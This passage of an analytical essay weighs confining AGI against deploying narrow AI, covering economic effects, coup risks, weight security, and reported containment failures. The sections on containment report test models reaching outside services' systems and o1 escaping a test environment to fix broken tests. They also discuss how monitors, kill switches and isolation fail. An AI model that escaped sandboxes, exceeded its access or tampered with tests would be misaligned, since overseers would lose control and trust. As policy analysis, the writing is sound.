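Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, examines an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy in a handful of companies. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth give AI companies their own lenient legal regime. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries such as energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. They come to control a large part of the world's cognitive labour, and can punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access. Carvalho acknowledges that the outcome depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up.

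Quarantine would remove one of these threats, because a company can't cut off customers who never had access. But it could also make the concentration worse. A company with the only AGI could profit without selling it, by using it to design better products than its competitors or to trade against them in financial markets. The competitors would have only narrow AI, and might not know why they kept losing.

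Carvalho's other fears depend more on widespread use. He expects elites to lose interest in public education and democracy once robots and AI can replace workers and soldiers. He also expects people to stop learning skills if they have to compete with machines that are better at everything. A strict quarantine would delay both, unless narrow AI were good enough to cause the same problems.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the extreme case. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. AI systems that could replace them would remove this check. The paper identifies three dangers: leaders could staff institutions with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities.

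A quarantine deliberately gives whoever controls the AGI exclusive access to it. This could also make secret loyalties easier to plant, because the controller could have the AGI design them into narrow systems that an army later bought, believing it had kept AGI out of its weapons.

No one has carried out a coup like this, and a confined AGI has some disadvantages for a plotter. It has no soldiers and can act only through people or systems already in use. The danger also depends on how the facility is run. If dozens of vetted staff from several countries could read every question, a plotter would find it hard to ask for help with a coup. Asking would be far easier at a company whose chief executive could use the AGI in private. On this point, an international laboratory such as MAGIC looks better than an internal-only policy at a single company, provided its member governments don't abuse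 it in turn.

### Oversight of internal use

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, even when the head of the company asks, and that auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. They also propose sharing the most powerful abilities among several independent groups to prevent a monopoly. This last proposal conflicts with confinement, since each new group is another place from which someone could steal the system. A government would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk that the owners would use the system to seize power.

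Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, where hardly any rules govern their use. They recommend that companies set policies on who may use a model internally and for what, and share some information with governments. A 2025 California law partly follows this approach by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the companies are assessing themselves, these summaries are only slightly better than nothing.

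Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) commits Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and the news agency ANI reports that Altman promised to match this at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see how staff use a model before the company decides what to write about it. For this to work, they would need access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish bad news, which neither company would find comfortable.

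Mills's article prompted calls for Congress to get involved. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year. Casar's idea seems useful and easy to carry out. Much of what the public knows about how the newest internal models behave comes from anonymous employees who spoke to one reporter, and testimony under oath would be easier to assess.

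Oversight of this kind would let outsiders see a confined AGI's influence and object to some of it, but the influence would continue because the company would still be using the system.

### Studying an AGI without using it

Preventing the influence altogether requires a study-only quarantine, in which nobody may use the AGI's answers. Most of the problems in this section would then disappear, because employees wouldn't act on its instructions, products wouldn't contain its code, and the owners couldn't use it to outcompete anyone.

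A study-only rule would sacrifice an enormous amount. Under it, Alpöge could not have published his proof. Doctors could not use any treatment the AGI discovered, even one that could pass a clinical trial. A company in Anthropic's position would lose the help that Claude now gives with a quarter of its research, while competitors without such a rule moved ahead. The rule would also forbid researchers to use the AGI's ideas about how to make AGI safe, which is presumably one of the main things they would want to know. If the AGI found a flaw in its own containment, a strict reading of the rule would prevent them from fixing it.

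Even then the separation wouldn't be complete, because researchers have to read an AGI's answers to study them, and those answers could influence the researchers. Business Today reports that researchers consider even internal testing risky.

A facility could instead release only answers that outsiders can verify and its staff judge harmless. This would be less safe than a study-only quarantine, but much easier to justify to a patient or a shareholder. The AGI would still influence the world by choosing which problems to solve, and the staff would still sometimes misjudge what was harmless. Under this rule, Alpöge could have published his proof on schedule, but Anthropic would have had to stop using Model 2 to write code for its products until someone could prove the code was correct.

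## Could narrow systems transform the economy on their own?

If an AGI were confined so that only a few checked answers came out, nearly all of the change in the economy would have to come from narrow AI. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, comes closest to estimating what that would cost. It compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one where AI agents can replace workers entirely.

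### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In Tool World, AI helps people with their jobs but never does a job by itself. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as the average worker, and their numbers can grow quickly as computing gets cheaper. He intends them as outer limits on what might happen, not as predictions.

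The model comes from standard growth theory, in which output depends on capital, labour and technology:

Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + wN))^0.65

K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and w is how many human workers each agent is worth. If the agents did nine times as much work as all the humans, the labour term would be ten times as large and output would be about 4.5 times as large, before any increase in K or A.

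Technology improves when researchers find new ideas, which get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In Agent World, AI agents also work as researchers, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. The number of agents depends on how much the economy spends on compute and how many agents each unit of compute can run.

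Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean size of the economy in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

After 20 years, tools leave the economy only 3 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World and ends up about 3.6 times as large.

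A few simulations with explosive growth account for much of that last figure. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate for 20 years would end up only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2 per cent a year, though that is still an enormous difference. In about 2 per cent of the simulations, Tool World came out slightly ahead because the agents were too few and too inefficient.

The result depends most on how many agents a unit of compute can run. Sytsma's range for this number spans a factor of 1,000, and he calls it "highly speculative". He also assumes that people and agents are perfect substitutes, that the transition causes no disruption, and that the agents are safe.

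The safety assumption matters most for a quarantine. Sytsma calculates that by 2045 Tool World would need to provide other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for the lost growth. He considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a risk of human extinction. Confining an AGI might sacrifice even less, because Agent World assumes that every agent is under control, and a country that confined an AGI because nobody could control it would not be giving up that world.

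The simulations also suggest how much a confined AGI could contribute through research alone. Growth barely rose in economies where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. It became extremely fast only where they made up more than 90 per cent, although those economies also had many agents doing other work. If the model is right, a facility that ran a few hundred copies of an AGI would add little to growth unless each copy was far more productive than Sytsma assumes. A facility that ran many millions might add a lot, but its staff could not check all the results.

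### Why the tools do so little in the model

Sytsma describes Tool World as a world of narrow systems, but his equations distinguish AI that assists people from AI that replaces them. A driverless taxi is narrow but replaces a driver, so it fits neither of his worlds. A general language model that helps a programmer counts as a tool.

Tool World's AI also helps only through research, with no direct effect on the production of goods and services. The boost it gives each researcher stays the same throughout a simulation, so a tool in 2045 is no more useful than one in 2025. Given those assumptions, a gain of 0.2 percentage points a year is unsurprising, and we can learn little from it about an economy full of driverless lorries and automated warehouses.

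*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers a better way to think about how far narrow AI could go, by dividing work into "bottleneck" and "accessory" work. The economy can keep growing indefinitely without more accessory work, but only if more bottleneck work gets done or the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples of possible bottlenecks are energy, logistics, science and decision-making. His examples of accessory work are crafts, fine dining and perhaps academic economics.

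Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to do all valuable work with enough compute, which is more demanding than the definition used here. With that ability and abundant compute, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output becomes:

output = a constant × (compute + human labour measured in compute)

In this analysis, human labour is measured by the compute it saves, and the economy then grows as fast as its compute. Narrow AI alone might automate most bottlenecks, but if even one still needed people, the supply of workers would eventually limit growth again.

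That limit could be a long way off. If narrow systems took over 80 per cent of all working hours at negligible cost and everyone moved to the remaining 20 per cent, output could rise fivefold before a shortage of people stopped it. Over 20 years, that is growth of more than 8 per cent a year, faster than the average in Sytsma's Agent World. If narrow systems took over half of all working hours, output could double, which would add about 3.5 per cent a year over the same period.

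These are best cases, since people don't change jobs that easily. But either would be a transformation on the scale of electricity, so to pass that test, narrow AI has to take over a large share of existing work but doesn't have to sustain growth forever.

### What narrow systems have changed so far

Weather forecasting is probably the clearest success. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a model trained on decades of weather records, could produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single chip. It beat the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. The European centre that runs that system began using its own AI model for daily forecasts in 2025.

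AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Waymo's driverless taxis were making more than 250,000 paid trips a week by April 2025.

AlphaFold and GraphCast each do one step of a longer job. A predicted protein shape can save a biologist months in the laboratory, but a drug based on it still has to go through clinical trials. An airline with a better weather forecast still has to decide which flights to cancel. A driverless taxi comes much closer to replacing a whole job, but Waymo and its predecessor at Google needed more than a decade to get driverless taxis working in a few cities.

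General models have spread much faster. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its launch. Chatbot users can't be compared directly with taxi trips, and many of them probably used it for minor tasks such as finding recipes. But OpenAI didn't have to build a new system for each use, whereas Waymo's driving system can't do other work such as bookkeeping. Judging by OpenAI's valuation, investors expect general models to make a great deal of money. General models are also catching up in fields where narrow systems had been strongest, as Anthropic's Mythos-class models did with some protein predictions.

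Much of the narrow AI in offices is also general AI restricted to narrow tasks. If these systems count as narrow, narrow AI is already changing office work. A stricter definition, limited to systems designed to be narrow, leaves those that make forecasts, predict protein shapes or drive taxis, and older software such as fraud detectors. These are valuable, but together they don't transform the economy as electricity did.

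### Building narrow systems without general ones

Engineers could try to replace those general models by training a separate system for every task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply to Drexler posted more than four years after his report, argues that this would be extremely wasteful. In its invented example, training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion per task. Training a general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. One task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate systems and just over $1 trillion with a general one.

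Real systems cost far less, but the same reasoning holds whenever different tasks require much of the same knowledge, and it matters most for small tasks. An insurer with millions of claims might pay for a purpose-built system, but a museum that gets 40 letters a week about objects people have found in their attics won't. A lot of office work is similarly small in scale.

The reply still predicts that specialised systems will survive, because general models cost more to run. A company would adapt a general model to a task and then shrink it as far as the task allowed. A translation model could probably shrink a lot, while a model doing a chief executive's job might need all its breadth. But every shrunken model could inherit the faults of the general model it came from.

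Broad training may also be necessary for learning some skills at all, as Michaud and colleagues found with their toy problem of telling whether the number of ones is odd or even. A network that could already solve it for each group of four positions only had to combine four answers to solve it for all 16. They suggest that the first layer of neurons could work out the four answers and a second could combine them. Networks with two such layers learned the 16-position problem in 27 of 40 cases, compared with 19 for networks with one, and learned it much faster.

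They also compared distillation with pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a large general network and retrain the rest to get a small specialist. In a test with handwritten digits, the specialist had to recognise the even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation and could produce smaller networks. Pruning also did better when they made a specialist in Python code from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta.

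But after some retraining, deleting parts of the language model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The researchers found no separate group of Python neurons that they could keep while deleting the rest. They also didn't test what else the pruned model could do. A company that used this method might get a cheap Python specialist that kept unwanted abilities, such as being quite good at chemistry.

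Developers can leave a subject out of the training data instead of trying to remove it from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material over up to 10,000 further training steps, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a question or through a search tool.

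Filtering like this produces a general model with a gap in its knowledge. That could reassure a government worried mainly about biological weapons, but it would do much less to reassure one that feared losing control of a system able to do almost everything else.

Whether engineers can make strong narrow systems without general models may depend on what makes today's models general. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a model has learned many separate skills, engineers should be able to move the ones they want into a small network. If it relies on a single method for everything, a narrow system as strong as the general one could be hard to build. Their experiments don't settle which is right, because separate skills can share neurons.

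Even if narrow systems have to be made from general models, those models don't have to be AGI. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, is a general model that is nowhere near AGI. A government could confine AGI and still let companies make narrow systems from weaker general models, though those general models would then be in circulation too.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if engineers could build every tool the economy needed, customers might turn those tools into agents that act for themselves. Gwern, an independent researcher, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such agents will be more profitable and more intelligent than systems that only advise people.

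The economic argument is that a person who approves each step eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If the person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast tool can only double the speed. People can also become the least reliable part. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves, but later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

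Customers also tend to want a result more than advice on how to get it. As Gwern points out, people who use a map application would rather already be at their destination than get directions and drive there.

Gwern argues that an agent can become more intelligent than a tool because it can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that no human game had contained. Similarly, a robot arm that learned only from records of random movements would hardly ever see a successful grip, while one that can try its best guess and then improve on it will soon see many. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool.

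The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Language models got much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, the passive kind of learning that Gwern considers inferior. But he also notes that GPT-3 could imitate an agent after this training alone, so the step from tool to agent may be short. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a more worrying case in which OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. According to the same page, companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

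Still, many of Gwern's best examples are narrow. AlphaGo plays only Go, and the high-speed trading programs he discusses only trade. His argument gives good reasons to expect narrow agents to replace narrow tools, but much weaker reasons to expect general agents to replace narrow agents. A split world requires only AGI to be confined, so other systems could still act without human approval.

Drexler argues that developers usually build a system with several abilities by combining specialised parts. A self-driving car that holds a conversation, for example, has separate parts for vision, planning and speech. He finds it hard to see what anyone would gain by putting every ability into a single agent. Specialised systems can also learn quickly by pooling their experience. A thousand cars that report to one developer gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and the cost of training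 is spread across all of them.

In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler includes task-focused agents among the components of his system. He and Gwern therefore disagree more about how much a single system needs to be able to do than about whether AI will act for itself.

### One insurance claim

When a burst pipe ruins a kitchen, an insurance claims handler reads the claim form and the plumber's report, checks the policy, estimates repair costs from photographs and looks for signs of fraud. The handler then decides what to pay and writes to the customer. Suppose the work takes an hour, including 15 minutes for the decision and the letter.

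Narrow tools might do everything except the last 15 minutes of work on each claim. Each handler could then process four times as many claims, but better tools could not raise that number further, which is the limit Gwern describes.

Now suppose the insurer lets the system settle routine claims by itself, and these are 80 per cent of the total. Handlers see only the difficult 20 per cent, which take them 30 minutes each. The average claim now takes six minutes of human time, so each handler can deal with ten times as many as at the start. The gain has more than doubled because the system can now act by itself, though it still can't do anything except process claims.

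Gwern's argument about learning applies here too. An insurer can be certain whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. A tool learns from the claims that staff choose to investigate. An agent could learn faster by investigating the claims it was least sure about, but some honest customers would wait longer to be paid.

Drexler's separate parts would also work well. The insurer could check its repair estimates against builders' bills and its fraud warnings against the results of investigations. If one part did badly, engineers could replace it without changing the others.

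Customers' letters are the hardest part of insurance claims to automate with a system that is narrow by design. An insurer could train a damage estimator only on photographs of water-damaged kitchens, but customers also write about their divorce, their pets, and the builder who has stopped answering the phone. To interpret these letters, an insurer would almost certainly start with a general language model and restrict it to claims, but it would not need an AGI.

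An AGI would help most with the difficult 20 per cent of claims. If a landlord, a tenant and a builder all blamed one another for the pipe, an AGI could read the lease, call the builder and work out who was legally responsible. That would save the last six minutes of human time per claim, but the insurer would already have saved the other 54 minutes without an AGI.

Narrow AI could transform the economy if most work is like this, as long as "narrow" includes weaker general models that companies have restricted to particular tasks. But if most work is more like the argument between the landlord, the tenant and the builder, confining AGI would prevent most of the gains.

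## What it would take to keep the system inside

Even if narrow AI did very well in the wider economy, the split between it and a confined AGI would end once the AGI got out. The AGI's owner would have to stop outsiders from stealing it, insiders from leaking it, operators from releasing it by mistake, and the system from acting on the outside world by itself. Confinement would cost the owner money, and almost every safeguard would also slow research.

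### Outsiders and insiders

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point on theft, draws on interviews with about 30 experts in security and AI. It lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and using military force. Protection against one gives little protection against the others, so a company with excellent software security can still have its model stolen in a break-in.

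Foreign intelligence services are the hardest outsiders to stop. RAND cites a statement by the FBI's director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of from the best-resourced states had never become public. A developer that has never noticed a theft therefore can't be sure none has occurred.

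The main safeguard is to keep only a few copies of the model's weights, on guarded machines, and to let people use the model only through software that makes copying hard. Limiting how fast data can leave also helps, because the weights are so large. If they fill two terabytes, a connection that carries a billion bits a second could send them out in about four and a half hours, while one that carries a million would need about six months. The slower connection could still carry about 40 pages of text a second.

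RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have had different sites in mind, since a limit that 30 researchers would never reach would shut down a service like ChatGPT.

Safeguards against insiders, who already have access, include background checks, logs of everything staff do with the weights, and a rule that sensitive steps need more than one person's approval. Reducing the number of people with access is more disruptive. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Researchers outside the small group could still question the model, but might not be able to examine its internals to find out why it gave a strange answer.

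Partners with access to a system also pose an insider risk. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. The group that reportedly got into Claude Mythos in April 2026 included a contractor.

Know-how is harder to confine than a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The obvious safeguard is to stop researchers from telling one another what they are doing, but that would also make it harder for them to come up with new ideas.

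OpenAI has reportedly done this in one field. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, its chief research officer told staff not to give the company's models mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, and internal work on the subject is now "need to know". OpenAI has not confirmed the report. If it is accurate, the company has accepted the risk that someone else will find a weakness in encryption first.

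### The system's own actions and its operators' mistakes

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models being tested in July 2026 reached the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, and that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models only after Hugging Face disclosed it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have revealed similar incidents.

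There may have been many more such incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Bonta's number is an allegation, and the incidents may vary a lot in seriousness. But if OpenAI's reply is true, there is reason to worry about the other labs too.

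To contain the system's own actions, a developer can cut its connections to outside networks, limit the tools it may use, monitor what it does and keep a reliable way to stop it. All of these measures take resources. OpenAI's new safety measures during development require 20 per cent more computing, according to eWeek. OpenAI said in August that stricter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

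People also have to run these safeguards properly. On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that an automatic monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it ought to stop, and someone shut it down by hand two and a half hours later.

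In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* notes that Control Room doesn't prevent a model from attempting something risky. The 35 seconds also start only after the monitor or a person has decided to intervene, and in September the people involved were confused about that decision.

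If Control Room breaks down or someone attacks it, frontier models can't continue their research work until it is running again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. That seems sensible, though it may discourage researchers from trying small ideas.

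### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts defences against theft into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they can probably stop. Each level includes everything required by the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
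| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights through copy-resistant software, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
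| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the model. RAND defines SL4 around operations that a leading agency can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 around the handful it cares about most. Stealing an AGI would surely be among those few, so a quarantine that has to last needs SL5.

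At SL5, all weights except the copies customers are using stay on a network with no outside connection. Even people with approved access can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. Guards inspect devices. The organisation makes its own software and hardware or gets them from an extremely reliable supplier. Security takes priority over keeping the system running.

The eight layers matter because any one of them may fail. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, an attacker would get through two layers one time in 100 and all eight one time in 100 million. Real layers are rarely that independent; for example, a bribed administrator may hold the keys to several of them.

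RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. Some measures might take years. Its experts also disagreed about how much protection the top levels would provide. A few thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Given this disagreement, a government that implemented every SL5 measure still couldn't be confident that its AGI was safe from theft.

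RAND's levels are based on the assumption that the thief is foreign. RAND warns that developers will find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. This matters for an international site such as MAGIC, because its host government would control the roads, the power supply and the police.

The security levels also cover only theft, copying and imitation of the weights. An isolated network would make it harder for the system to act outside, but SL5 does not test whether the system can do so, or whether it might persuade a guard to help.

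### How close developers have come

Anthropic introduced stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including limits on how fast data could leave its network and rules that prevented any one person from controlling some kinds of access to the weights. Anthropic said it aimed to stop most criminal groups, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That is roughly SL3 without much of its protection against insiders.

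Google DeepMind had adopted RAND's levels in its safety framework a few months earlier, as recommended targets for models that reach certain dangerous abilities. These targets are useful for planning, but they don't measure how secure the company is today.

OpenAI describes its security mainly by listing measures. *Strengthening cyber resilience* mentions access controls, hardened infrastructure, restrictions on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme against insider threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, adds a rule that is important for any quarantine. It requires safeguards as soon as a model in development reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. GPT-6 Astra reached that level for cybersecurity in 2026.

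The leading developers therefore seem closer to the middle of RAND's scale than to the top. They may have improved their defences more than they have said, since companies have good reasons to keep the details secret. But they serve their best models to customers over the internet, and RAND judged in 2024 that standard methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The July incident also suggests that OpenAI did not always know what its own models were doing. If a developer can miss that, it could probably also fail to notice a competent spy.

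### OpenAI's pauses and its November statement

OpenAI has twice stopped work on its strongest models because of containment problems. Fortune reports that it paused some training for two weeks after the July incident. After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* indicates that the company had also stopped using its most advanced systems internally.

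Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

OpenAI set out its wider approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI concluded from the events of July that it can't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. The company has rebuilt its research systems with several barriers between the models and the internet, and it now asks for stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

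Anthropic has taken at least one similar step. Exame reports that it temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access.

The 11-day pause is encouraging evidence that a company will stop its most valuable work for containment. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It's harder to tell whether a company could keep this up for the many years a quarantine would have to last.

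OpenAI's isolation also ends once the company starts using a model internally. Staff can then give the model wider access to the internet, their Slack messages, and the company's code and internal systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI acknowledges the greater risk at this stage and relies more on the model's own good behaviour, system-level protections and live monitoring. A quarantined AGI would have to stay under the strict rules used in training for as long as it was in use.

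### Why a useful system is hard to isolate

A general system needs data, tools, staff and software updates, and each of these is a channel through the barrier.

Suppose a guarded facility uses its AGI to look for cancer drugs. The AGI needs the latest papers and patient records, which staff could check and carry in on drives. Its information would then always be a few days or weeks old, a delay that is tolerable in cancer research but far too long for stopping a cyberattack. The AGI also needs to test its ideas. A simulated laboratory inside the barrier would be safest, but the simulation can be wrong about what the researchers most want to know. A real laboratory would require the facility to order chemicals, repair instruments and eventually send something out.

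Updating software fixes known flaws but also brings in new code that outsiders wrote. A site that met RAND's highest security level would have to write much of its own software or get it from very few suppliers, and its researchers would often work with worse tools than their competitors use.

Staff carry the AGI's answers out of the facility, and its overseers could also carry information out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its models and systems. Depending on the work, this can include source code, training data, saved versions of models and conversations with staff. This access is probably good for safety, because outsiders may notice failures that OpenAI has missed, but it also gives spies four more organisations to target.

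Disconnecting a site from the internet removes the easiest channel for theft but doesn't make it impossible. RAND lists attacks on isolated networks and names Iran's nuclear programme as a well-protected target that suffered a serious breach.

A study-only site could prevent leaks of the weights much more easily than a company could. Suppose each person with access to the weights independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them each year. With 30 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 3 per cent a year. With 3,000 people, it is about 95 per cent. The real gap should be smaller, because most employees of an AI company have no access to the weights, and good software can make copying difficult for those who do. But even the site with 30 people would have about a 26 per cent chance of a leak within ten years.

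The small site would also avoid the hardest technical problem at SL5, which is running models for customers. RAND says that developers need more research before they can do this. A study-only site has no customers, so it could switch the system off for a week to inspect it and refuse any tool that needed an outside connection. Nobody would lose money if an answer took a day.

But somebody has to train the AGI before anyone can study it, and training on the scale of GPT-6 Astra involves a large company's engineers, suppliers and data centres. A government could build a very large study site around the training centre, or it could move the finished weights to a smaller site. If it moved the weights, the developer would have to find and destroy every other copy, including backups and half-finished versions that might be nearly as capable.

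Most of the advantages also disappear if the site begins to do useful work. Engineers would ask for more tools, partners would ask for access, and every day of downtime would cost money. The site would then be a secure laboratory inside a company with thousands of employees, which would provide some protection but would not isolate the system well.

### The smallpox comparison

The world has kept the smallpox virus in something close to a study-only quarantine for more than 40 years. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Governments have authorised only two places to keep the virus, one in Atlanta in the United States and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO inspects both and must approve research on the virus. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978.

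The 1978 case shows how a respectable laboratory can fail. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She didn't work with the virus, but she caught it and died that September. Investigators never agreed on how it had reached her. Her death helped persuade other laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over. An AGI facility could also fail in a way that nobody fully understood afterwards, and could harm people who had nothing to do with it.

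Even a careful count of an AGI's copies can miss one. In July 2014, a scientist clearing out a storage room on a government research campus in Maryland found six vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus. For more than 30 years, officials had believed that the only American stock was in Atlanta. The equivalent for AGI would be a forgotten backup, and investigators might have to search many places to find it.

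An authorised keeper can also cheat. The Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox in bulk as a weapon while Moscow held one of the two official collections, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the weapons programme who later moved to the United States. Inspectors who count vials can't easily tell what a government is doing in another building, and they would have at least as much trouble with software.

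The comparison fails partly because a stolen AGI would be easier to copy. Someone who stole smallpox would need skill and equipment to grow more of it, whereas a thief with a two-terabyte file could copy it perfectly within hours. An outbreak is also easier to notice, because people fall ill. In Birmingham, doctors traced and vaccinated Parker's contacts, and only her mother also caught the disease. A stolen AGI would cause no visible harm until somebody used it, and there is no vaccine for the people it might affect.

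Commercial value makes an even bigger difference. Nobody makes money from smallpox, and even the vaccine uses a different virus, so the labs that hold it lose almost nothing by keeping it locked away. Even so, governments have failed to agree on destroying the last stocks, which they first planned to do by the end of 1993. To keep an AGI confined, its owner would have to forgo large profits and justify that to investors every quarter.

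Even a perfectly secure freezer doesn't prevent someone from making a new virus. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company, without needing anything from the smallpox stocks in Atlanta or Novosibirsk.

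## Could others be kept from building the same thing?

Even if a developer kept its AGI perfectly confined, the split between confined AGI and widely used narrow AI would end once another company released an equally capable system, because anyone could then get the same abilities elsewhere. The first developer would be paying for security and giving up sales for very little benefit, and would probably start selling too.

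How the rival releases its system also matters. If the rival sells access over the internet, a government can order it to stop, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Nobody can recall open weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines that no one monitors.

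### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that, by this measure, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

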